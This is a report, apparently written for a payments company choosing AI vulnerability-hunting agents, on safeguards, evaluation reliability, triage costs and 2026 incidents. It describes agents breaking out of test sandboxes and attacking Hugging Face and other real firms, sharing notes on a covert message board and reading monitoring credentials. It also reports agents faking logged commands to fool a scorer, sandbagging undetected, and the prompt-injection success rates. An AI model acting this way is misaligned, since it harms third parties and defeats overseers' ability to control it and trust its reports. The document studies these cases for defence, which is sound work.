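Testers usually measure capability with some of the provider's safeguards off, which is called reduced-safeguard testing. With the filters on, a low score might mean either that the model was weak or that a filter had stopped it. The provider also has to know what the model could do without filters to decide how strong they need to be.

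Wang and colleagues ran their main tests through OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes, with the filters off. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, its successes fell from 120 to none. In 88.2% of cases the filters stopped the agent before it had used a single tool, and in the rest it never got beyond studying the target. The researchers used ordinary instructions for this comparison, so it doesn't show how well the filters would resist somebody determined to get round them.

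A score of 120 therefore doesn't apply to the product an ordinary customer buys. For the payments company, the right figure is probably between zero and 120, because an access programme removes some filters and leaves others. The company would have to measure it on its own access tier.

Tests run with "safeguards off" can also differ in which safeguards are removed. In the tests that Anthropic reviewed in July, it had turned off the classifiers and monitoring but kept the model's safety training. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training as well. Safety training can lower a capability score even when the classifiers are off, because the model may refuse tasks. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23.

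Even when a model doesn't refuse, its score may overstate or understate its capability. On 21 July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer somewhere instead of working it out will look more capable than it is. A score can also be too low because the model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this in an evaluation without OpenAI's monitors catching it. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade them, so this doesn't show that Astra would do it unprompted.

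### Tasks with no solution

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI re-examined the ExploitGym tasks it had been using. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks its agents had discussed in their messages to one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

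Nobody has proved that all 198 tasks are impossible, and an agent that quickly solves its task has little reason to ask for help. Agents also work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the exchange of messages. So the figures don't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of a long run. They do show that the misbehavior was concentrated in a part of the benchmark where the intended route didn't work.

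Other testers have seen the same pattern. Epoch AI reports that when AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge, the model tried to get into the evaluation infrastructure. In a separate AISI test in July, some of the instructions wrongly implied that the agent could not finish without leaving its scope. AISI's *Incident Report* lists this as one cause of the actions that agents took against real people and organisations. But some agents took such actions even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

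Anthropic has since tested this deliberately in two sets of simulations, in which all the systems and people were simulated. In the first, a model had to capture a flag that it could reach only by going outside its stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. In the second, the model had an ordinary coding task that it couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

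| Model | Severely harmful action in the flag exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in the coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape in the coding tasks, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the capture-the-flag exercises. A buyer who saw only the coding result would greatly overestimate how safe the model is. A security team should give more weight to the capture-the-flag result, because those exercises are closer to the work it would use the model for.

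An AI auditor ran the simulations and actively tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the percentages, so they are not estimates of how often this would happen in normal use. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also expressed the belief that something about its surroundings was fake, and it was right. This makes the results only slightly less alarming, because in the earlier incidents Claude models had reached the same conclusion about systems that were real.

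Part of the difference between models seems to come from training. Anthropic has training exercises in which the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. It left these out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and its staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Buyers face a milder form of the same choice, because a tool that never gives up will look better in a trial.

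### What instructions can change

Anthropic also used the record of an incident in which Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company, restarting the model from just before the attack with small changes to what it saw. With no changes, the model interacted with the company's systems in about 69% of reruns, though often only by reading pages or data. Adding a record showing that the company was a real business, several years old, made almost no difference. The rate fell to about 23%, nearly all of it reading, when the target displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator's instructions prohibited access.

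Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real but treated the attack as authorised, so telling it about ownership didn't help, whereas prohibiting the attack did. Mythos 5 behaved differently in reruns of its own incident. Hints that it was on the real internet made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An instruction that works on one model may therefore not work on another.

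A list of permitted targets can also leave gaps. According to OpenAI, the instructions for the July test at AISI listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. They did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet connection, which AISI had opened for downloading tools.

Giving the agent a way to stop also seems to help. In another experiment, Anthropic told an internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. The model did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target had gone down. When Anthropic restarted it from a later point, where it was already debating whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns in only 40% of reruns. In one of the real incidents, an early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command to do so didn't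 work.

A vulnerability-finding agent will often meet tasks that it can't complete. If the payments company has secured part of its copied network well, breaking into a particular server may be impossible, and the agent should report that. Testers who want to measure capability should check beforehand that each task can be solved by the intended route. To test whether the agent stays in scope, they should include some tasks that can't be solved that way, in an environment that would contain the agent if it tried to leave. Mixing solvable and unsolvable tasks without knowing which are which makes the capability score unreliable and can put other people's systems at risk.

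### The hundredfold drop

OpenAI's research tests used a simple harness and short, general instructions. After the incident, the company built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its scope while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that using the harness and system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) from its products could reduce the rate of these attempts more than 100-fold. This is some of the best evidence that an organisation can influence an agent's behaviour without changing the model.

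OpenAI's result is also less precise than it sounds. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and its report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another. OpenAI writes that the tendency "can" fall this far, which may describe the best case. Because OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

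A ratio also leaves out how often violations still happen, which a team that runs its agent every night would want to know. A hundredfold drop would leave violations in one run in 200 if half of the runs with the simple harness had led to one, but in one run in 10,000 if the original rate had been 1%.

The result might not apply to the payments company. If the company connects the model to a harness its own engineers wrote, it gets neither the production harness nor its prompt. Its set-up may then be closer to OpenAI's research set-up than to the product. The company can copy the idea by writing clear limits into its own prompt, but it would have to repeat the test to find out whether that worked.

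Tests of newer models have produced conflicting results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. But AISI reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

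Both findings could be correct. OpenAI measured a wide range of behaviour across everyday coding work, while AISI looked for a particular kind of attack. A model may improve on average and still get worse in an unusual situation. AISI's finding deserves more weight for a team that plans to use the model for attacks. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable across settings.

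### Resistance to hostile text

Prompt injection can make an agent act out of scope even if it would otherwise follow its instructions. Most measurements of this use general-purpose agents, and few cover agents that hunt for vulnerabilities.

The best recent figure comes from OpenAI's automated tests, in which an AI attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from about one in 27 to about one in 476.

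An attacker can try more than once, though. If someone plants 500 hostile passages in an open-source package, and each has an independent 0.21% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 65%. Real passages wouldn't be independent, since a model that resists one may resist similar ones for the same reason. But an attacker can also improve the wording after each failure.

OpenAI trained Astra with the same kind of automated attacker that it uses in the test, so an attacker with a different approach might do better. The test covers hidden instructions that redirect the agent, but it may not cover text that merely persuades the agent to dismiss a real flaw.

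### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the payments company runs its agent 300 times on tempting tasks and sees no violation. If each run has probability p of a violation, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p) to the power of n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest violation rate that the results can't rule out at 95% confidence. That rate is about 3 divided by n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 runs it is about 1%, so a company that starts 20 runs a night could still average one violation every five nights.

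Detecting rare events takes far more runs. In Anthropic's first review, six runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event that rare, a tester would need about 70,000 runs, which would take more than nine years at 20 a night. A test of 300 runs would have only about a 1.3% chance of including one.

The calculation wrongly assumes that the runs were independent. Four of the six affected runs repeated the same exercise, and in all four the agent attacked the same company, whose name resembled the fictional target's. All six took place in one partner's environment, with the same mistake in its network settings. Such a mistake can make every run that depends on it go wrong in the same way. Agents can also influence each other directly, as OpenAI's did by leaving messages.

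A clean record is much less reassuring when the runs are not independent. Suppose the 300 runs are ten tasks repeated 30 times each, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on the task. The company then has only ten independent observations, and ten clean results are consistent with a true rate of up to about 26%. The company therefore learns more by testing more kinds of task than by repeating the same few.

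The count was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant records missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident from January. This brought the total to seven runs in four incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to security, and found no other case as serious.

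A rate of about one in 69 million, from dividing seven by 481 million, would mean very little because most of those records came from work in which the model had no reason to attack anything. Neither total isolates the runs that would matter most to the payments company, in which the agent was stuck and had a way out.

AISI's July test gives an idea of how often agents can go out of scope when the task is hard and the internet connection is deliberately left open. They did so in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. The 8% figure is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's original rate, but the conditions were so different that neither figure can be used as a general rate at which agents leave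 their scope.

### What a buyer can learn from a score

A success in a capability test shows that a model can do at least that much with the tester's harness and budget. A failure is weaker evidence, because a longer run or a newer version might have succeeded. The payments company can reasonably conclude from the range results that a leading model with few safeguards could move through a network like its copied one. It should isolate that network on this assumption, whichever product it buys.

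Scores are less useful for choosing between good models. In ExploitGym, each model ran in a particular harness and Mythos Preview had extra instructions, so its 157 successes against GPT-5.5's 120 reflect those differences as well as the models themselves. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to 12. It also solved 26 tasks that no other model solved under the standard time limit, which supports using a second model to check for missed flaws.

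The company should also check how closely the test matches its own software. ExploitGym focuses on exploits that take control of a program, mostly through memory errors, so its scores are a poor guide to how well a model finds flaws in business logic. The company can learn that only through supervised use of the model on its own code.

AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A model that anyone can download may therefore be only two or three versions behind the ones that providers restrict, and the company should contain the self-hosted model it keeps for emergencies accordingly.

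The company should question a vendor's claim that its tool stays in scope more closely than it questions a capability score. It should ask which version the vendor tested, in which harness, with which safeguards and for how long. It should also ask how many of the tasks had no solution within scope, because an agent that can finish its task within scope has little reason to go outside it.

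## Results from supervised use on real code

In most benchmarks, the tester knows where the flaws are, but nobody knows how many flaws a company's own code contains. A person therefore has to check whether each flaw an agent reports is real, whether an attacker could reach it and who should fix it. Several organisations have published accounts of this work. The conditions were not controlled as they would be in a test, but the accounts are closer than any benchmark to the payments company's first plan, which is to search its own source code.

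### The UK government's pilot

The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and a government department, ran a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used leading models to search public code for vulnerabilities. Specialists from the NCSC and AISI worked with them. The organisers let the teams build their own tools and built on whatever had worked best that week. The UK government describes three of the resulting designs.

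One team passed each repository, a project's store of code, through six AI stages: triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each stage challenged the work of the one before. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A finding went further only after a team member had checked every line, confirmed the exposure and dealt with false positives.

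Another team first ran conventional scanners to produce a ranked list of possible problems. A model used the list as leads while checking the source code for common weaknesses listed in standard catalogues. Separate agents then tried to combine individual findings into attack paths, and a final stage assessed whether each finding was viable.

The third design came from a department that had audited hundreds of its services. The department condensed the audit into five sets of reusable instructions for the model, each covering a different area of security, so that every operator would search every repository the same way.

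The government describes the human check in detail only for the six-stage design. For the pilot as a whole, it says a human expert stayed involved in "anything that mattered". A company that copies the other two designs should specify the check more precisely, because otherwise a model may decide what matters.

The teams reported 407 findings. The worst would have let an outsider bypass a login, read data or run their own code on a government machine. Departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections in place. They fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The government's own account says that departments patched the critical and high-risk issues they judged exploitable. It doesn't give the number patched, though Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reports that the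 government patched hundreds of flaws.

One critical flaw was in the automation around a major digital service's code. An outsider could have made that automation run their own code, and perhaps obtained the access tokens it used, by posting a specially written comment on a proposed change. The payments company's policy covers "code the company owns", and the team should make sure this includes build scripts, which are easy to forget because customers never see them.

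### Why the pilot started with public code

Anyone can download public code, so sending it to a model provider discloses nothing new. Departments had also reviewed this code before publishing it, so they could share it with little further checking. That removed most of the questions about passwords in the code, the provider's data retention and which countries' laws apply. Some questions remained because the models' answers described unpatched flaws in public services. Public code is also a sensible place to start because attackers can search it for flaws in the same way.

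The government plans a second phase with more departments, more models and closed code. Before using the models on closed code, staff will have to remove credentials and personal data, and may need permission from suppliers who wrote parts of the code. The results could also change, because closed code has had fewer outside readers and so may contain more old mistakes, although these will usually be harder for an attacker without a copy to find.

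iTnews put the government's December total at more than 1,300 flaws in 18 departments, or about 72 per department, compared with about 45 per organisation in the first month. The later total may include the earlier findings, and the models and the code may have changed too, so the increase doesn't show that the tools improved by that much.

Nearly all of the payments company's code is closed, so it can't start as quickly as the government did. It could begin with the open-source packages in its products while it cleans up its own repositories.

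### What £32 per finding leaves out

The models cost £13,000 for the month, or about £32 per finding, counting only tokens. If each organisation had sent three people for one day a week over four weeks, the total would have been 108 working days. At £400 a day, staff would have cost £43,200, more than three times as much as the models. This would raise the cost per finding to about £138, excluding the cost of fixes.

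The government hasn't said how many of the 407 findings were false positives or flaws that departments already knew about. If half were real and new, each of those would have cost about £276 on the same assumptions. This might still be good value, since a single flaw that exposes a login system can cost far more. But the low price of tokens makes it easy to produce more findings than people can check.

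### How many findings hold up

Several companies with access to restricted models have published figures. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) covers the Firefox browser, and Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers more than fifty of the company's repositories. Aggarwal's *Project Glasswing* describes 30 days of experiments at HackerOne, which runs bug bounties. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives totals for partners as of May, and Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of flaws its models have found in open-source software.

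| Source | Findings | How many held up | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, on Firefox | 271 bugs from Mythos Preview in one release | Mozilla fixed all 271; no count of false reports | 423 security fixes in April, from all sources |
| Anthropic, on Cloudflare | 2,000, of which 400 high or critical | False positive rate "better than human testers", with no figure | No figure |
| Aggarwal, on HackerOne | "Hundreds" | No figure | One critical flaw in under 48 hours |
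| Anthropic, on open-source projects, to 2 November | 37,966 candidates | 94.2% of the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed | 629 patched out of 5,087 reported |

The 94.2% is less reassuring than it looks because of what Anthropic counts as valid. The outside firms decide whether a bug is real, and the figure includes bugs already reported and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix. It also covers only about a sixth of the candidates. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), candidates include every distinct crash or suspected flaw before any triage.

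A scanner's success rate can depend heavily on whether ordinary bugs count as successes. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data transfer tool built into billions of devices, describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that an Anthropic scanning service sent to the project in November. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw the report described. In total, 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The maintainers had recently raised their bar for what counts as a vulnerability, so another project might have accepted more.

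An earlier report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, which the security team reduced to one after several hours of work (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*).

Models also overrate severity. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. A team that uses the model's severity ratings to decide what to check first will therefore spend some of its time on less serious problems.

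Mozilla avoids some of this work. Its harness has to produce a test case that triggers each bug. Engineers then rate a memory error as high severity if it crashes the program in a recognisable way, without building an exploit. Mozilla warns that one such bug is usually not enough to take over the browser, so its 180 high-severity findings are not 180 working attacks. This is a sensible trade-off for a browser maker, because fixing a doubtful bug can take less effort than arguing about it.

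Cloudflare saw more false positives in code written in C and C++, which let programmers make memory errors that languages such as Rust prevent. It also found that models asked to look for bugs will report some whether or not the code contains any. To reduce false positives, Cloudflare has a second agent, with a different prompt, try to disprove each finding. This agent can't report findings of its own. Another stage, which Cloudflare considers the most important, checks whether an outsider could reach the flaw.

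### When a working exploit is still a false alarm

Bajaj and colleagues had similar results on a wider range of targets. Their agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, each with a demonstration that the agents had run against a local copy. A second round of AI triage removed about half. The researchers checked the rest by hand and still found many false positives.

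Some flaws existed only in the test environment. In one case, an automated process exposed cloud credentials, but only a developer who already had access to the organisation's credentials could start it. Other reports reflected a misunderstanding of what the application was for. An agent warned that one user could see another's data, although the business rules allowed both of them to see it.

The second kind of mistake matters a lot to a payments company. An agent may report as a flaw that a finance director can see payments a colleague approved, even though the customer wants this. Running the program can't show whether the access is intended, so someone who knows the product has to check such findings, and that person will usually have other work.

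The division of work between agents and people varied by target. In the Linux kernel, the team's AI-assisted methods found around 200 distinct crashes, and more than 20 of the bugs have received CVE numbers so far. In Windows drivers, most of the flaws the agents flagged were false positives. The team had no source code for most drivers and no easy way to run them, so it used a tool to check whether any input could reach each suspected flaw. People still had to triage the remaining candidates.

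The agents needed the most human help with device firmware. One agent reported a flaw in Bluetooth encryption, then withdrew the report after captured radio traffic showed that the device never used the affected code. An agent had asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth monitoring device to get such evidence and had recommended specific models.

False negatives are harder to detect. Bajaj and colleagues point out that an agent may identify ten possible flaws and drop some without testing them. HackerOne therefore keeps a separate record of findings that the model raised and then dismissed. It also rejects any run that covered too little of the code, since a report on a small part can look as complete as a report on everything. Cloudflare estimates that a single agent session usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository. The payments company should log which files each run examined,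 and treat a short list of findings as a good sign only if coverage was high.

### No control group

None of these organisations had a comparison group, such as human testers who searched the same code with the same budget. Witts reports that Paul Chichester of the UK NCSC said government teams were finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find, but this was his impression rather than the result of a trial.

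Anthropic's Firefox comparison has a similar weakness. Mozilla fixed more than ten times as many bugs with Mythos Preview as it had two releases earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. But Mozilla attributes the increase to both better models and much better techniques for using them, so not all of it is due to the model. HackerOne came closer to a fair test by running its comparison in two harnesses. Mythos found more flaws than earlier models in both, with comparable precision, though HackerOne published no numbers.

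The UK government concluded that the structure of the pipeline matters more than the model. Cloudflare's experience suggests that this holds for finding bugs but less so for exploiting them. In its harness, other leading models found many of the same bugs but tended to stop before combining them into a working attack. The payments company can probably use a generally available model for a first search of its source code and put its effort into the pipeline.

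Participants also choose what to publish. Cloudflare and HackerOne sell security services, Anthropic sells the model, and a company that found nothing interesting has little reason to write about it. In June, VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities, pointed out that Anthropic had claimed 88 published advisories while its public ledger listed only 27 fixed flaws. The ledger has since grown to 7,349 entries, most of them digital fingerprints that outsiders can later check against the published details. The fingerprints make it hard to invent a finding afterwards, but the ledger doesn't cover searches that failed.

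The reports disclose some failures. Cloudflare says that a few AI-written patches fixed the original bug but silently broke something else. Mozilla's logs recorded many failed attempts by agents to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that engineers had closed with a design change. These attempts are some of the most useful evidence in the reports because they suggest that removing a whole class of flaw works against agents too.

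Stenberg, who doesn't sell the tool, gives the most critical account, but even he accepts that invented reports have almost disappeared since the spring. He now complains that good reports arrive faster than the maintainers can handle them. Since 26 October, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, partly so that more volunteers can help. The payments company's plan to wait 90 days before publishing would therefore not keep such a flaw in curl secret.

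### When the queue grows without limit

Anthropic says that human triage limits how many flaws it can report, and some open-source maintainers have asked it to slow down because they need more time to write patches. In May, a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Companies can patch their own code faster, and customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. But companies are also limited in how many flaws they can triage and patch, and the payments company can work out its own limit before it schedules any runs.

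Suppose a run produces f findings on average, checking each finding takes m minutes, and staff have H hours a week for checking. They can check 60H/m findings a week. If the company makes r runs a week and r × f is larger than 60H/m, the queue of unchecked findings grows without limit.

The company's two security engineers can each spare ten hours a week, so H is 20. If a check takes 30 minutes, they can check 40 findings a week. An agent that runs five nights a week and reports 12 findings a night produces 60. The queue then grows by 20 a week and reaches 260 after three months, which is more than six weeks of checking. An extra day of checking would shorten the queue briefly, but it would keep growing until the company ran the agent less often, reduced the time per check or added staff hours.

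Confirmed flaws then join a second queue, for repair. Suppose 30% of findings are real, each takes a developer four hours to fix and test, and developers can give 40 hours a week:

| Runs a week | Findings | Checking hours needed (20 available) | Repair hours needed (40 available) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 12 | 29 | Both teams keep up |
| 3 | 36 | 18 | 43 | Unfixed flaws accumulate |
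| 5 | 60 | 30 | 48, from the 40 findings checked | Both queues grow |

Three runs a week would seem manageable to the security engineers, who would finish their checks with two hours to spare, but the list of confirmed, unfixed flaws would grow by almost one a week.

A second agent that removes half the findings, as in the web application study, would halve the checking. It wouldn't reduce the repair work unless it also discarded real flaws, so the limit would still be two runs.

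The company shouldn't plan to use all of its capacity, because some runs will produce far more findings than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average number of items waiting or in progress is u/(1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. This gives 4 items at 80% and 19 at 95%. The real queue would probably be longer, because findings arrive in batches after a run. Two runs a week would use 60% of the checking time and 72% of the repair time, which leaves a reasonable margin.

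These inputs are all guesses, and 30 minutes may be optimistic given how long the curl team spent on five findings. At 90 minutes per check, the engineers could check only 13 findings a week, or about one run's worth. The company should time every check during its first few runs and recalculate each month. The number of findings per run will probably fall once the agent has found the easier flaws, though a new model may raise it again.

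The acceptable use policy could then include a fifth clause that lets operators start a scheduled run only if staff can check its expected findings within a week and no confirmed serious flaw has passed its repair deadline. The head of security should be able to make an exception for a narrow search, for example when a supplier announces a flaw and the company needs to know whether its own code has the same mistake.

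## Tests that reached real systems in 2026

An AI agent that leaves its test environment can harm people who never agreed to take part. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly broke into real systems, or tried to, during security tests at OpenAI, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and in an environment built by Irregular, a testing contractor. At OpenAI, the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a server that supplied software packages. In the other cases, the testers had left an internet connection open, by mistake or on purpose.

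The payments company can learn more from the decisions people made around these tests than from the break-ins. In most cases, signs of trouble were in the logs for days or months before anyone acted on them.

### Warnings at OpenAI from May to July

The trouble at OpenAI began outside security testing. According to OpenAI, on 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but it had no internet access to open them. It spent a long time looking for a workaround and tried unsuccessfully to get out through the package server. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI hadn't meant these agents to communicate, but they shared a login to the server, so others found the notes and began to add their own.

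By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using tips from this message board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI's timeline lists no response in May.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

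OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Scanning is normal in a security test, so such an alert is easy to dismiss. But the message board should have caused more concern than the scanning did, because it showed that agents OpenAI meant to keep apart were communicating, which meant a boundary had already failed. A rule like the payments company's fourth clause would have ended this run two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

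Instead, the agents carried on for another week, until their traffic overloaded and crashed the server on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an administrator account that the agents had created and add-ons that let them run commands. The outage therefore contributed at least as much to the discovery as the earlier security alert did.

OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the flaw, removed the shared login from new workloads and reported the flaw to the server's maker. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server.

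OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about but left the server where the agents could reach it, with its own route to the internet. The rebuild erased the old messages, but the model could still have kept what it had learned. OpenAI notes that the agents that set up the new message board ran on a model it had trained while the earlier board existed. Ordinary incident response has no step for removing what a model learned in training.

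Responders knew about the board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. Whoever approved the restart may therefore have thought that only one server had been compromised and that it had been repaired.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Early on 11 July, agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data, and by the afternoon they could run commands on it. From there, they gained administrator-level access to several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents had also taken over a container belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal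 and used it as a base for the attack.

The attack slowed before Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report that many of the agents, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They think an outside process probably ended those runs, but they don't know which one. Nobody at OpenAI was trying to stop the attack yet, so the slowdown looks like luck, and the damage could easily have been worse.

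Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led its staff back to ExploitGym, and they began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in at its systems. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI connected its runs to the break-in nine days after it happened and 23 days after the June alert.

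Meanwhile, the agents had gone further into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Agents also read 956 stored secrets that day, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A monitoring tool is less dependable if the agents it monitors can reach its credentials. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data.

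### What METR and Redwood Research found

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose cyber filters OpenAI had turned off for the test.

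The Decoder described the agents' goal as stealing test solutions, and OpenAI also says they were looking for solutions online. But Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents wanted to find out how the test was scored. Within hours of starting the main board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They had read the ExploitGym paper, though, and expected a second check on how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for a way to cheat on it too. If this account is right, hundreds of agents attacked a company to get past a check that OpenAI wasn't running, and they could have passed by submitting the flags.

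The evidence on motive is fairly limited. It comes partly from an AI system's classification of 100 agents, which gave the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to inspect those classifications closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

There is better evidence that the agents knew they were exceeding their authorization. Their instructions limited them to the assigned flaw, and one agent wrote in its recorded reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." One agent called the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but went on using the stolen credentials. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack escalated, more than 90% took part.

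Some agents also falsified the record of what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the examples the investigators found were small trials, and the tampering seemed aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. But OpenAI supplied the transcripts that contained altered entries, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. This is another reason for the payments company to check transcripts against network logs that the agent can't reach.

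OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The warnings in May, the later damage to OpenAI's systems and the quality of the company's response were out of scope. OpenAI could also redact the report, although the investigators say that, apart from what they note, it withheld nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

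They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though that model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Outsiders have therefore checked what the agents did much more thoroughly than why people let the test continue. The only detailed account of the June and July decisions comes from the company that made them.

### Three incidents in Irregular's environment, then a fourth

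OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular, which had built the exercises, and the three affected organisations. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest activity dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months.

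The prompts described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access. The machines had access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company had checked. The prompts also did not limit where the model could look for the flag. The false statement was probably worse than no statement, because it gave the model a reason to treat any real company it found as part of the exercise.

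Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get what it needed from its assigned target and then found a real company with almost the same name. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its recorded reasoning that the system was real, and it carried on. In its July account, Anthropic reported stolen credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that, in the most aggressive run, the model downloaded all the users' email addresses and deleted a user's account.

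Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early on, it noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then convinced itself otherwise. It needed an email account to register and a phone number to get the account, so it looked for ways to get money to buy a number before finding an email service that didn't require one. Fifteen systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to enter the company's live database.

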